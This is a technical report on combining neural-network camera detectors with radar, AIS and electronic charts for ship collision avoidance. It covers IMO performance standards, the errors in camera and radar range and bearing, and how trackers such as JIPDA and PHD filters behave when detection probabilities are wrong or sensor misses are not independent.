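# Backing learned camera detectors with radar, AIS and charts in ship perception

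## The four sources of information and why they are combined

Ship perception means detecting what is on the water around a vessel, such as other ships, small boats, buoys, debris and the shore. On a conventional ship, an officer does this by looking out of the window and reading instruments. Autonomous ships, and crewed ships with automated navigation aids, use software for part of the work, and that software now often includes neural networks that find objects in camera images. These networks make mistakes, and engineers cannot tell in advance, by inspecting a network, which boats it will miss. Designers therefore usually combine the camera with three older sources that most large ships already carry: radar, radio reports from the Automatic Identification System (AIS), and the electronic navigational chart (ENC).

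MarineLink's *SEA.AI, Anschütz to Integrate Machine Vision into Autonomics Navigation Suite* (2026) reports that the camera-system maker SEA.AI will supply the bridge-equipment maker Anschütz with software that distinguishes vessels from buoys, floating debris and people in the water. The article, which is based on the companies' own account, presents the usual division of roles, with radar, charts and AIS as the "backbone" of collision avoidance and the camera as an addition that covers their gaps. However, much of the safety argument for learned detectors depends on radar, charts and AIS to cover the camera's gaps.

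Engineers use the word channel for a sensor or data source together with its own processing, which turns the data into claims about objects. A radar channel, for example, consists of the antenna, the filters behind it and the software that tracks its echoes.

### What each channel reports

A camera detector is a neural network that takes an image from a visible-light or thermal camera and returns a list of objects. Each entry has a box (a rectangle of pixels), a class such as "cargo ship" or "buoy", and a confidence score, usually between 0 and 1. The software discards entries that score below a threshold set by the designers. Unless someone has calibrated the network on suitable data, a score of 0.9 does not necessarily mean a 90% chance that the detection is correct.

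The threshold sets the balance between missed detections and false alarms. A missed detection is a real object within a channel's intended range that the channel does not report. A false alarm is a report that matches no real object, such as a box drawn around a breaking wave. Lowering the threshold makes the channel report more faint boats, but also more waves.

A single camera does not measure range directly. The detector's box around a target gives its direction, but a nearby dinghy and a distant tanker can fill the same number of pixels, so software has to infer distance from other clues, with errors that depend on the geometry. The camera's strength is detail. *Navigational Safety of Marine Surface Vehicles in Restricted Visibility* (Liu, Song and colleagues, 2026) compares shipboard sensors and lists visible-light cameras as suited to daytime detection and to confirming what a target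 is. Thermal cameras, which record emitted heat, extend detection into the night at a coarser resolution, typically 640 by 512 pixels.

Marine radar measures range directly. A rotating antenna sends out radio pulses and receives their reflections. The delay gives the distance, and the direction of the antenna gives the bearing. An echo from one nautical mile (1,852 metres) away returns after about 12 microseconds. Filters reduce reflections from waves and rain, which radar engineers call clutter. Tracking software then links the remaining echoes from successive turns of the antenna into a track, a running estimate of one object's position and motion.

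The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, sets minimum performance standards for ships' radar. IMO's *Adoption of the Revised Performance Standards for Radar Equipment* (2004) counts a target as detected when it shows in at least 8 of 10 scans, with a false-alarm probability of one in ten thousand. Without clutter, a radar should detect a ship of more than 5,000 gross tonnage (a measure of enclosed volume) at 11 nautical miles and one of more than 500 at 8. It should detect a 10-metre boat without a radar reflector at 3.4 nautical miles on X-band, the shorter of the two wavelengths in use, and at 3.0 on S-band. IMO accepts that waves and rain will shorten these ranges. Its standard calls for controls that suppress clutter and for tests in clutter against a benchmark target, and the manufacturer has to state the loss of performance in the user manual.

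Radar reveals little about what a target is. The strength of an echo depends on the target's size, shape, material and angle, so a steel buoy can look much like a small boat. An echo must also be acquired as a target before it can be tracked. IMO requires automatic acquisition only on ships of 10,000 gross tonnage and above. On smaller ships, an officer may have to select each echo by hand unless the autonomy system adds its own tracker.

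AIS adds the other ship's identity. That ship's transponder broadcasts messages over VHF radio to every receiver in range. The US Coast Guard's *Class A AIS Position Report (Messages 1, 2, and 3)* lists fields that include the ship's identity number, position, course, speed, heading and rate of turn, and a status such as "at anchor" or "engaged in fishing". A second message, sent every six minutes, adds name, type, dimensions and destination. The position nearly always comes from GPS. An AIS report can therefore be no more accurate than the other ship's own sensors and the data its crew typed in.

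How often a vessel sends AIS reports depends on its equipment and speed. Class A equipment, which satisfies IMO's carriage rule, transmits every 10 seconds on a steady course below 14 knots and every 2 seconds above 23 knots, according to *Technical characteristics for VHF automatic identification system using time division multiple access* (2026), a standard from ITU, the UN agency for radio. The simplest Class B sets, which smaller craft use, normally transmit every 30 seconds above 2 knots, so a boat travelling at 13 knots covers about 200 metres between messages.

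The carriage rule decides who appears on AIS at all. As IMO's *AIS transponders* sets out, it covers:

- ships of 300 gross tonnage and upwards on international voyages
- cargo ships of 500 gross tonnage and upwards on domestic voyages
- all passenger ships, whatever their size

Ships required to carry AIS must keep it running, except where international rules protect navigational information, and a flag state may exempt some of them altogether. The Government of Canada's *Which Ships use the Automatic Identification System?* notes that the international requirement does not cover pleasure craft, fishing vessels or warships, and that a master may sometimes switch off a mandatory transponder on professional judgement. It warns bridge officers that other vessels may be nearby even when the AIS display shows none.

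The fourth source, the ENC, is the official digital chart rather than a sensor. NOAA's *Nautical Charts & Pubs* describes it as a vector database of chart features, meaning that it stores separate objects, each with a position and attributes, instead of a picture of a paper chart. It holds coastline, depths, wrecks, buoys, lights and channel limits, and hydrographic offices issue regular corrections. Software needs the ship's own position and heading to compare the chart with a camera image.

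Charts don't show ships, and they show fixed objects only where someone has surveyed them. The accuracy of these surveys varies widely. The International Hydrographic Organization's *New guide on accuracy of depth information in Electronic Navigational Charts* (2020) warns that an obstacle's charted position can be wrong by as much as 500 metres and its charted depth by as much as 7 metres. Buoys can also drift from their charted positions.

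The rest of this report depends on the distinction between a source that missed an object and one that could never have reported it. A radar that loses a 10-metre boat at one mile has missed it. A rowing boat, however, is outside AIS coverage because it does not have to transmit, and charts do not show moving vessels. A ship with all four sources may therefore have only two, the camera and the radar, that could have reported a rowing boat ahead.

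### Two ways of combining them

In late fusion, each channel first produces its own detections or tracks, and a later step matches those that belong to the same object. Ordinary bridge equipment already does a simple version of this. Under its radar standard, IMO expects the display to merge a radar track and an AIS report that agree closely enough in position and motion, and to show the AIS symbol by default. If the two later stop matching, the display shows them as two targets again, without sounding an alarm.

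In learned fusion, one neural network combines data from several sensors before it reports any object. This can detect a faint boat that no single sensor would have reported alone. However, it leaves no separate radar result to compare with the camera's, unless the designers also process the radar data separately, outside the network.

### One approaching ship

An autonomous ferry and a coaster of 2,000 gross tonnage are closing at 24 knots, or 0.4 nautical miles a minute. In clear conditions, the ferry's radar should show the coaster at 8 miles, about 20 minutes before the two meet. IMO requires the tracker to show the trend of the coaster's motion within one minute of starting a track and to predict that motion within three, which leaves about 17 minutes before they meet.

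From the track the software works out how near the ships will pass if neither turns. Write **r** for the coaster's position relative to the ferry and **v** for its relative velocity. The time to the closest point of approach is

t = −(**r** · **v**) / |**v**|²

and the distance at that moment is |**r** + t**v**|. If both values fall below preset limits, the system raises an alarm or begins to plan a manoeuvre. AIS messages have meanwhile given the coaster a name and a reported course. At a few miles the camera detector starts to return boxes labelled "cargo ship" on the same bearing, and the fusion software attaches them to the track. The ferry turns to starboard early, and by enough for the coaster's officer to notice, then watches the range until the coaster is clear. A camera miss in this encounter would have cost almost nothing.

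If the coaster were replaced by a 10-metre wooden boat with no transponder or reflector, closing at the same speed, radar that just meets the standard would show it in calm water at 3.4 miles, 8½ minutes before the vessels would meet. A good prediction of the boat's motion would come with 5½ minutes left. In a choppy sea, the radar may lose the boat's echo among the waves, leaving only the camera to detect it. If the camera detector first reports the boat at half a mile, the ferry has 75 seconds to act.

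How long a miss lasts matters more than how often single misses occur. A tracker keeps a target through a few missed frames by predicting its position, and the IMO asks radar trackers to hold any target that is clearly visible in 5 of 10 scans. A detector that misses a boat in a random third of frames may do little harm, but one that misses the same boat in every frame for two minutes is dangerous, because no track exists and the planner treats the water as free. Test scores that count each frame separately can hide this difference.

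### The duty to look out

The collision regulations, which bind ships worldwide, already require something close to fusion. Rule 5, as printed in the US Coast Guard's *USCG Amalgamated Navigation Rules International & U.S. Inland*, requires every vessel to keep a proper look-out at all times "by sight and hearing as well as by all available means", so that those in charge can judge the situation and the risk of collision. A crew with a working radar must therefore use it even when the view looks clear, while still keeping watch by eye.

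Rule 7 governs how ships judge the risk of collision from what the look-out finds. The risk exists if the compass bearing of an approaching vessel does not appreciably change, and a ship in doubt must assume that it exists. The rule also forbids assumptions based on "scanty information, especially scanty radar information". It was written for officers who might judge a ship's course from two or three echoes, but it applies well enough to software. A camera detection in a single frame is scanty information, and so is an empty radar screen in a rough sea. Under Rule 6, on safe speed, ships with radar must consider that it may not detect small vessels, ice and other floating objects at an adequate range.

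Together, the rules make it hard to defend a system that takes the water to be empty because one source shows nothing there. They do not specify how reliable each source has to be.

### Safety cases and the assurance burden

That question belongs to the safety case, which is a documented argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in stated conditions. For the ferry, the top claim might be that collisions on one crossing will be rarer than an agreed rate. Narrower claims about the steering, the planner and the perception system support it, each with its own tests and analyses.

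The assurance burden is the amount and strength of evidence that a regulator or owner requires before anyone may rely on a component for safety. It can be very large for a learned detector. If the ferry may overlook no more than one boat in 10,000 encounters, the developer needs about 30,000 separate and representative encounters without a miss to show this by testing with 95 per cent confidence. The number needed is roughly three divided by the permitted rate, so a permitted rate of one in 100 would require about 300.

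Adding radar as a second channel can reduce the number of boats a ferry overlooks. If the camera and the radar each miss one boat in 100, and their misses are independent, both will miss the same boat only one time in 10,000. That could justify giving the camera credit, meaning a lighter requirement because something else guards against the same hazard. But if the radar misses exactly the boats that the camera misses, the ferry still overlooks one in 100.

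### Complementary, redundant, independent

People often use these three words as if they meant the same thing.

Channels are complementary when they supply different information about the scene. For example, the camera shows that the object ahead of the ferry is a sailing yacht, and the radar shows that it is 1.8 miles away. Together they give the ferry more information than either could alone, but the camera does not take over measuring range if the radar stops, and the radar cannot recognise a sail if the camera stops.

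Channels are redundant when each can do the same job, so one can continue if the other fails. For example, a ship with an X-band and an S-band radar can track a coaster with either. Redundant channels can still fail together if they share a component, such as a power supply or heading sensor used by both radars.

For a given kind of object in given conditions, two channels are independent when a miss by one does not change the probability of a miss by the other, so that P(both miss) = P(camera misses) × P(radar misses). For example, a camera detector might miss a large container ship in clear weather because its hull has an unusual paint scheme that was absent from the training images. Paint makes no practical difference to the radar echo of a steel ship that size, so the radar is still as likely to detect it. With the same sensors, misses are not independent for a low wooden boat in a steep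 sea, because the waves that hide the hull from the camera also create clutter that masks its radar echo.

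## What a camera and a radar each measure: bearing and range

When a camera and a radar both detect a boat, they place it at slightly different points on the water. The size of the difference to expect depends on its direction, and software that compares the two positions has to allow for this. A camera gives an accurate bearing and a rough range, while a radar gives an accurate range and a rougher bearing.

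### Range from a single camera

Software can estimate range from one image because ships float on a surface at a known height. Suppose the camera is h metres above the water and the line of sight to a ship's waterline slopes down at an angle α below horizontal. On a flat sea tan α = h/R, where R is the range, and for small angles in radians

R ≈ h / α

From a camera 20 m up, a waterline at 1 km is 1.15° below horizontal and one at 2 km is 0.57° below. All the water from 2 km to the horizon has to fit into less than half a degree. Differentiating the formula gives the range error that follows from a small angle error δα:

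δR ≈ (R² / h) δα

An angle error of 0.05° (0.00087 radians) therefore causes a range error of about 44 m at 1 km and 175 m at 2 km. Doubling the distance quadruples the error, and doubling the camera's height halves it. The error is larger when the measured angle is too small. At 2 km, an angle 0.05° too small puts the ship about 190 m too far away, while an angle 0.05° too large puts it about 160 m too near.

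On a wide-angle camera, 0.05° is about a pixel and a half. *NavEYE* (Liu, Liang and colleagues, 2026) describes a shipboard camera mounted 12.5 m above the water, with 1,080 rows of pixels covering 36.7° vertically. A vertical error of one pixel in its image shifts the estimated range by nearly 50 m at 1 km and nearly 200 m at 2 km. For an accurate range, the bottom edge of the detector's box would have to match the waterline almost exactly. If the box includes some of the hull's reflection, the ship appears too close.

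Szulc and Iwanowski (2026), in *Analytical Modeling and Correction of Distance Error in Homography-Based Ground-Plane Mapping*, derive the same square law for road cameras whose calibration puts the horizon slightly too high or too low. In simulation, fitting a curve to three objects at known distances reduced the error by a median of 90%. Road cameras are fixed, but on a ship the horizon moves up and down in the image with every wave, so a correction fitted once cannot remove the changing part of the error.

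### Roll, pitch and the horizon

To measure an angle below horizontal, the software has to know where horizontal is. An error in the measured pitch goes straight into α for a ship dead ahead, and an error in the measured roll does the same for a ship abeam. At a relative bearing β between the two, the errors mix:

δα ≈ δpitch · cos β + δroll · sin β

(The signs depend on the convention.) These tilt errors barely change the bearing of an object near the horizon, so a camera on a moving ship can still measure bearing well.

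Motion sensors measure pitch and roll, but a small boat's accelerations disturb the readings. Kiefer, Quan and Zell (2025), in *Approximate Supervised Object Distance Estimation on Unmanned Surface Vehicles*, tested range estimates from pitch and roll against known distances to buoys and docked boats. The mean error was 35 m, and 40% of the estimates were outliers. A detector trained to output a distance with each box did better, with a mean error of 15 m and 12% outliers. However, the network's errors by distance band range from 18 m for boats within 100 m to 75 m for boats at 400–500 m. These are hard to reconcile with an overall mean of 15 m, so the ranking of the methods is probably more reliable than the figures.

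Learned distance estimates remain rough. *3rd Workshop on Maritime Computer Vision (MaCVi) 2025* (Kiefer, Žust and colleagues, 2025) reports a competition to estimate distances to buoys in 2,268 test images. The two best entries had relative errors of about 15% and mean absolute errors of 51 and 54 m. A network that judges distance partly by apparent size can also misjudge the distance to an unusually small or large buoy.

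The visible horizon is another reference for measuring distance. *Distance by Vertical Angle* (1968), a note for navigators, describes how to find the distance to a ship by measuring the angle between its waterline and the horizon, then adding the dip, which is the angle by which the visible horizon lies below true horizontal. For an eye 20 m above the sea, the formula in *Explanation of Navigation Tables* puts the horizon about 9.5 nautical miles away, and the formula in Kaplan's *Depression of a Foreground Reference Line* (2018) gives a dip of about 0.13°. If software left out the dip, it would overestimate the distance to a ship 2 km away by more than 500 m.

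Kaplan's formula also corrects for the curve of the sea and the bending of light by the air. The flat-sea formula ignores both, so with a camera 20 m above the water, its range is about 25 m too short for a ship at 2 km and about 370 m too short for one at 5 km.

Neural networks can also find the horizon line. In *HorizonNet for visual terrain navigation* (2026), a network located it in panoramic images from a 4-metre boat with an average error below 0.1°. The images came from one day in an archipelago. An edge-finding algorithm produced the reference lines, and no separate sensor confirmed the camera's orientation. For a camera 20 m up, even a 0.1° error causes a range error of 350 m at 2 km. Fog, darkness or land can also hide the horizon. If the software mistakes a shoreline 3 km away for the horizon, a ship at 1 km appears nearly 300 m too far away.

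### What the radar standard requires

The IMO radar standard sets a bearing accuracy of 1° and a range accuracy of 30 m or 1% of the range scale in use, whichever is greater. A range error of 30 m corresponds to an error of 0.2 microseconds in the echo's return time. Bearing is less exact because the radar beam has some width, so a small target returns echoes over a spread of angles. A bearing error of 1° shifts the target's measured position sideways by 17 m at 1 km and 35 m at 2 km.

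The range error that the IMO standard allows a radar depends on the range scale the operator has selected. It is 30 m on the 1.5-mile scale, 111 m on the 6-mile scale and 222 m on the 12-mile scale, which is more than the camera's 175 m error in the 2 km example. A good radar may be much more accurate than the standard requires, but the standard alone does not justify assuming this in a safety case. For automatically tracked targets, IMO allows errors of 50 m (or 1% of the target's range) in range and 2° in bearing, which is 70 m sideways at 2 km.

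Liu and colleagues put a GPS logger on a 62-metre ferry near Zhoushan, China, and compared its recorded positions with those from the NavEYE ship's radar. The radar's root-mean-square position error was about 215 m, against 87 m for the ferry's AIS reports. The radar error was almost as large as the allowance on the 12-mile scale. The radar operator selected targets by hand and changed the range scale during the voyage, so the result describes one installation in ordinary use and does not show the best that radar can do.

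Both sensors measure bearing relative to the ship, and the software adds the ship's heading to get a true bearing. If the gyrocompass is wrong by 1°, the camera and radar bearings shift together and still match. The error can be detected only by comparing them with something outside the ship, such as an AIS position or a charted buoy. If the camera is mounted 1° out of line, its bearings differ from the radar's by 1° on every target. Timing can cause a similar difference. On a ship turning at 1° a second, bearings from an image and a radar echo recorded one second apart differ by 1° unless the software corrects for the turn.

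### How accurate camera bearings are at sea

In *Vessel Bearing Estimation Using Visible and Thermal Imaging* (2023), Gorad, Hassan and Särkkä measured the bearings of passing ships from the *Megastar*, a ferry between Helsinki and Tallinn. They mounted a visible-light camera and a thermal camera, each with a field of view of about 20°, on the ferry's command deck and recorded on two days in 2021. A neural network drew a box around each ship it detected, and software converted the centre of the box into a bearing.

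The root-mean-square bearing error, measured against AIS, was 0.43° for the visible camera and 0.28° for the thermal camera. Combining the two and smoothing the result over time reduced the error to 0.17°, or about 6 m sideways at 2 km. The smoothing uses later measurements to correct earlier ones, so a ship could not have computed the same estimate in real time.

The 0.17° also comes from a single ship, the *Viking XPRS*, because AIS data were missing for the others. The team had set the cameras' mounting angles by comparing images with AIS bearings, which would have removed most of any constant misalignment before the test. For another ferry, the *Silja Europa*, the visible and thermal bearings differed by a few degrees, possibly because the ship was close. A 200-metre ship seen side-on at 3 km spans nearly 4°, so the centre of its box may not line up with its AIS antenna or its strongest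 radar echo.

### A test of cameras against radar

In *Low Altitude Georeferencing for Imaging Sensors in Maritime Tracking* (2020), Helgesen, Brekke and colleagues compared camera tracking with radar tracking. They set up a visible camera and a thermal camera on land near Oslo, only 3 m above the water, and used a small commercial radar as the benchmark. The targets were an aluminium boat and a kayak with a radar reflector, and both carried smartphones that logged their GPS positions. The tests covered ranges of 100 to 400 m, by day and by night.

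A neural network drew a box around each target, and an edge-finding step moved the bottom of the box to the waterline. The software then extended a line from the camera through that point until it met the sea surface, which it treated as flat. The same tracking method processed the camera and radar detections.

| Sensor | Time to start a track | Track breaks | Time without a track | Time more than 15 m off | False tracks |
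|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radar | 15 s | 28 | 393 s | 18 s | 20 |
| Visible camera | 42 s (1.4 s by day) | 170 | 123 s | 103 s | 87 |
| Thermal camera | 5 s | 341 | 307 s | 197 s | 113 |
| Both cameras | 5 s | 450 | 274 s | 212 s | 223 |

Helgesen and colleagues conclude that the cameras held tracks more reliably than the radar but located targets less accurately. The cameras did spend less total time without a track, but each camera alone had 6 to 12 times as many breaks as the radar, though shorter ones. Short breaks are usually less of a problem for collision avoidance, because a tracker can predict the target's motion until detections resume. Some of the tracks counted as false were real boats without GPS loggers, but the visible camera's detector also tended to report seabirds.

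The poor positions match the range formula's prediction for a camera this low. At 400 m, one pixel spans about 17 m of range on the visible camera and about 70 m on the coarser thermal one. The rig stood still on land and the water was calm, so the test left out roll and pitch. But the short ranges did not favour the radar, which sometimes merged targets that were close together.

Other work suggests that fixed cameras in a port estimate position reasonably well. Carrillo Perez reports average errors of 18 m at up to 400 m and 44 m between 400 and 1,200 m. In *Maritime Tracking with Georeferenced Multi-Camera Fusion*, Helgesen, Stahl and Brekke (2023) tested cameras on the research ferry *milliAmpere*. The combined cameras beat a lidar, which measures range with laser pulses, on several measures of detection and tracking. The ferry result is encouraging for cameras at close range, but it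 is weak evidence about ranges of a kilometre or more.

### Combining the two errors

An error ellipse marks the area where a target probably lies. For a ship 2 km ahead, the camera's ellipse is long and thin, with a standard deviation of 175 m along the line of sight and 15 m across it, using the *Megastar* visible camera's 0.43° error. The radar's ellipse is nearly round, at 30 m along and 35 m across, if we treat the IMO limits as standard deviations.

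When the errors are independent, the best combination weights each measurement by the inverse of its variance. Along each axis the combined standard deviation σ follows from

1/σ² = 1/σ_camera² + 1/σ_radar²

This gives an error of 29.6 m along the line of sight and 13.8 m across it. Adding the camera reduces the range error by less than half a metre but cuts the sideways error by more than half. If the ellipses point in different directions, the same rule applies to their covariance matrices, which describe each ellipse's size and orientation: Σ = (Σ_camera⁻¹ + Σ_radar⁻¹)⁻¹.

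The accuracy of the combined position depends on how accurate the assumed errors are. With the figures above, the camera gets about 3% of the weight in range, so a camera range that is 175 m wrong moves the combined position by 5 m. If the designers had assumed a camera range error of 50 m, the same mistake would move it by 46 m. Averaging more images does not reduce a tilt error that is the same in every frame.

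Published systems can get these weights wrong. Liu and colleagues write that NavEYE relies more on radar than on AIS when a ship is close. But the error variances they report give AIS more than 99.9% of the weight at every distance.

### What each sensor can check

The same ellipses show that the camera is a good test of radar bearing but a poor test of radar range. At 2 km, the expected difference between camera and radar has a standard deviation of 38 m across the line of sight and 178 m along it. A check that tolerates differences of up to two standard deviations would flag a radar bearing that is wrong by a little over 2°, but would usually miss a 300 m error in radar range.

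Camera boxes are hard to match to radar targets when two ships lie on nearly the same bearing. IMO requires a radar to show two such ships separately if they are 40 m apart in range, but their boxes in the camera image may overlap or sit one above the other. Liu and colleagues measured how often NavEYE matched a camera box to the correct ship in the combined radar and AIS data. Using bearing alone, it was right 32% of the time overall, with 76% in open water, 18% in ports and 13% in narrow channels. Adding a distance cue, based on how high the bottom of the box sat in the image, raised the overall figure to 83%. The team set the matching weights separately for each type of water and used all its labelled images for testing, so performance on a new route could be lower.

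A correct camera detection can become dangerous if it is matched to the wrong radar track. Suppose a small boat is 800 m ahead of an autonomous ferry, in line with a coaster at 3 km. The camera detects the boat, but the radar has lost it among the waves and tracks only the coaster. Software that matches by bearing alone gives the boat the coaster's range. At a closing speed of 24 knots, the planner would then allow about four minutes for an encounter that is 65 seconds away. Even a rough camera range would prevent this mistake, because for a camera 20 m above the water, an angle error of 0.05° shifts the range by only 28 m at 800 m. However, a rough camera range could not reliably separate two vessels at 2 km and 2.3 km.

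## Combining separate detections in a classical tracker

A ship that combines radar and cameras has to match their detections again with every radar rotation and every image. In late fusion, a program called a tracker does this matching. It keeps a list of tracks and updates it whenever a sensor delivers new data. The methods come from radar engineering and are decades older than today's camera detectors. They need only a few numbers about each sensor, mainly how often it detects a real object and how often it reports a false one. If those numbers are wrong, adding a sensor can make the tracking worse.

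### One cycle of the tracker

Suppose the tracker already has a track on a small boat, and the radar antenna has completed another rotation. The tracker first predicts the boat's current position, usually by assuming that it kept its course and speed. At 12 knots, the boat would have moved about 15 m during a 2.5-second rotation. The prediction is less certain than the last estimate because the boat may have turned or slowed down.

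The tracker then places a gate around the predicted position and considers only the detections inside it. The usual test is

d² = **ν**ᵀ **S**⁻¹ **ν** ≤ g

where **ν** is the difference between the detected and predicted positions, and **S** is the covariance matrix that combines the uncertainties of both. For positions on the water, setting g to 9.2 keeps 99% of the correct detections if the errors follow a normal distribution. If the prediction is uncertain by 20 m sideways and the radar by 35 m, the combined uncertainty is 40 m and the gate extends about 122 m to each side. A smaller gate would lose boats that turn, and a larger one would let in more wave echoes.

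Next, the tracker assigns a detection to the boat and moves the track towards it. The standard method, the Kalman filter, calculates the size of the move from the uncertainties in the prediction and the detection. Here 20² / (20² + 35²) is about 0.25, so in the sideways direction the track moves a quarter of the way from the prediction to the echo. Camera detections go through the same steps.

The last step updates the existence probability, the probability that the track corresponds to a real object. A detection outside every gate starts a new track with a low probability. The tracker reports a track to the planner once its probability passes an upper threshold, and deletes the track when the probability falls below a lower one. Simpler trackers count detections instead, for example confirming a track after three detections and deleting it after 30 misses in a row.

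Designers can check the assumed errors by averaging d² over many detections, which should give about 2 for positions on the water. Helgesen and colleagues obtained 2.06 for the radar, 2.14 for the visible camera and 2.64 for the thermal camera in their shore test near Oslo. The thermal camera's real errors were therefore probably about 15% larger than the tracker assumed.

### Joint assignment in JIPDA

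When two boats are close together, their gates overlap and either echo could belong to either boat. A simple tracker picks the single best pairing and discards the rest. Joint integrated probabilistic data association (JIPDA), which Mušicki and Evans published in 2004, weighs all possible pairings instead. It assumes that each object causes at most one detection per scan and that each detection comes from at most one object. Two tracks and two detections allow seven combinations, including those in which a boat went undetected or an echo was false. JIPDA calculates the probability of each combination and moves each track to the average of the resulting estimates, weighted by those probabilities.

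The number of combinations grows quickly, reaching 1,546 for five tracks and five detections, so practical versions use shortcuts. *Comments on "Variations of Joint Integrated Data Association"* (Gaglione, Braca and colleagues, 2024) describes one version that lists every combination for small groups of targets and keeps only the eight most probable for larger groups.

"Integrated" means that the same calculation updates the existence probability. If r is the probability before the new scan, the probability after it is

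r⁺ = rL / (1 − r + rL)

L is a likelihood ratio. It compares how probable the sensor's result would be if the object were there with how probable it would be if the object were not. For a track with no close neighbours and a wide gate,

L = 1 − P_D + P_D · Σ f(z) / λ

where P_D is the probability that the sensor detects the object, λ is the density of false alarms, and f(z) is the probability density of a true detection at position z. The sum runs over the detections in the gate. A detection near the predicted position in calm water raises r a great deal. One near the edge of the gate, among many wave echoes, raises it much less. If the gate is empty, L is 1 − P_D and the existence probability falls.

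### A radar echo with no camera detection

In a simplified example, each sensor either reports something in the gate or reports nothing. Suppose a track has an existence probability of 0.5, or odds of 1 to 1. The radar detects a real boat with probability 0.9 and reports a false echo in the gate with probability 0.05. For the camera, the corresponding probabilities are 0.8 and 0.02. The radar now reports an echo, and the camera reports nothing.

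The radar echo multiplies the odds by 0.9 / 0.05 = 18. The lack of a camera detection multiplies them by (1 − 0.8) / (1 − 0.02) = 0.204. The resulting odds are 3.7 to 1, or an existence probability of about 0.79.

If fog has cut the camera's true detection probability to 0.1, the lack of a camera detection is only weak evidence against a boat being there. The correct factor is (1 − 0.1) / (1 − 0.02) = 0.918, which gives odds of 16.5 to 1 and a probability of about 0.94. With a reporting threshold of 0.9, the tracker should report the boat to the planner, but a tracker that still uses a detection probability of 0.8 would not.

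The error grows with every camera frame. After one radar echo and five frames without a detection, the tracker that ignores the fog would give the boat an existence probability of 0.006. The correct value would be 0.92, even if the five misses were independent.

Some versions of JIPDA reduce this problem by also estimating visibility, the probability that a sensor can currently detect an object, given that it exists. Suppose the tracker starts with a 90% probability that the boat is visible to the camera, and that whether it is visible does not change over the five frames. After those frames pass without a camera detection, the existence probability is 0.64 instead of 0.006, and the visibility has fallen from 90% to 0.3%, meaning that the camera almost certainly cannot detect the boat if it exists. The drawback is that a false radar track can survive in the same way, as a supposed boat that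 the camera cannot detect.

A visibility probability shared by all sensors would work less well here, because the radar echo would count as evidence that the camera should detect the boat too. Researchers at SINTEF and Kongsberg therefore gave each type of sensor its own visibility state in *Maritime object tracking from a commercial vessel using radars, electro-optical cameras and navigational instruments* (2025). They used two radars and 12 cameras on a commercial ship on the Norwegian coast. The tracker appeared to keep tracks on objects that one type of sensor had temporarily lost, but the team had no independent record of where the objects were.

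### Detection probabilities are hard to know

The example depends on knowing how likely each sensor is to detect the boat. *Context-Aware Sensor Modeling for Asynchronous Multi-Sensor Tracking in Stone Soup* (Larsen and Mathiassen, 2026) measured what happens when a tracker uses the wrong detection probability, using radar and lidar data recorded from an unmanned boat. The radar updated 0.8 times a second and covered 50 to 1,612 m, apart from a blind sector behind the boat. The lidar updated 10 times a second but detected targets reliably only up to 50 m, and not at all beyond 80 m.

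Their main tracker was a probability hypothesis density (PHD) filter, which gives each possible target a weight that behaves much like the probability that the target exists. One configuration set the detection probability to 0.4 everywhere for both sensors. Each lidar scan without a detection therefore multiplied a distant boat's weight by 0.6, even though the boat was beyond the lidar's range. About 12 such scans arrived between radar updates, enough to reduce the weight to 0.2% of its earlier value.

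The scores below run from 0 to 100 and combine how well the tracker found and located the targets with how consistently it kept their identities.

| Tracker and sensors | Assumed detection probability | Both recordings | Traffic at mixed ranges | Close formation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PHD, radar only | Fixed | 74.3 | 85.6 | 63.0 |
| PHD, radar and lidar | Fixed | 42.0 | 10.1 | 57.3 |
| PHD, radar and lidar | Depends on sensor coverage | 80.1 | 89.5 | 71.4 |
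| JPDA, radar and lidar | Fixed | 67.5 | 71.2 | 64.3 |

JPDA is the older form of JIPDA, without existence probabilities. Here it started and ended tracks by counting detections. It was less affected by the wrong detection probability than the PHD filter was, but still scored lower overall than the PHD filter with radar alone. Adding a working sensor with an incorrect description therefore made tracking worse. A rough description by range and blind sector was enough to fix this.

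A camera that delivers 10 images a second could cause the same failure, and its detection probability is harder to describe. Larsen and Mathiassen set their values by hand from the known coverage of the two sensors, but a camera's detection probability also depends on fog, glare, the size of the boat and whether similar boats appeared in the training images.

Radar has a milder form of this problem. Wilthil, Bar-Shalom and colleagues (2019), in *Estimation of Target Detectability for Maritime Target Tracking in the PDA Framework*, note that a vessel's detection probability changes with the sea state and the vessel's angle to the radar. They propose estimating this probability during tracking, either from the number of detections in the gate or jointly with the probability that the target exists. Both methods did significantly better than standard trackers, but they need an existing track,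 so they cannot help with a boat that no sensor has detected yet.

The tracker used by the ferry researchers at the Norwegian University of Science and Technology (NTNU) needs accurate true and false detection rates for every sensor, and these rates may vary from place to place. In a student project for Autosit, a research project on situational awareness, they report a lack of standard tools for checking these rates.

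### Independence is a separate assumption

Multiplying the radar and camera factors also assumes that the two sensors' detections are conditionally independent, meaning independent given whether the boat exists. This assumption can be false even when each sensor's detection probability is accurate.

If neither sensor reports the boat, the existence probability falls from 0.5 to 0.021 with the original figures. But for low boats in a steep sea, the camera might miss 80% of the boats that the radar misses, instead of 20%. The correct probability is then 0.079, nearly four times as high. The tracker would be too confident that the water is clear in the case that matters most for safety.

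Successive images from one camera are also not independent. If the network does not recognise a certain type of boat, a fifth frame without a detection adds almost no evidence to the first. A tracker that multiplies in a separate factor for each frame counts one persistent mistake as five pieces of evidence. A visibility state helps because it allows repeated misses to share a lasting cause, but designers still have to choose how quickly visibility can change.

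Some fusion methods deliberately make one sensor's detections depend on another's. *Surface Vessels Detection and Tracking Method and Datasets with Multi-Source Data Fusion* (Huang, Feng and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that matches AIS, radar and camera tracks and feeds the fused result back to the separate sensors. If the radar track continues but the camera track stops, the system looks for the missing vessel where the fused track predicts it. This may well recover real vessels, but a camera detection found with the help of radar does not independently confirm the radar track. A tracker that treated it as independent would count the radar evidence twice. The system also uses a neural network to find vessels in the radar images, so its radar channel has its own weaknesses from training.

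### Tests around the *milliAmpere* ferry

In *Sensor Combinations in Heterogeneous Multi-sensor Fusion for Maritime Target Tracking* (2019), Helgesen, Brekke and colleagues at NTNU tested JIPDA with several combinations of radar, lidar, a visible camera and a thermal camera. Their tracker used existence and visibility probabilities, and they checked its results against boats carrying GPS receivers. The choice between radar and lidar was largely a trade-off between starting tracks quickly and avoiding false ones.

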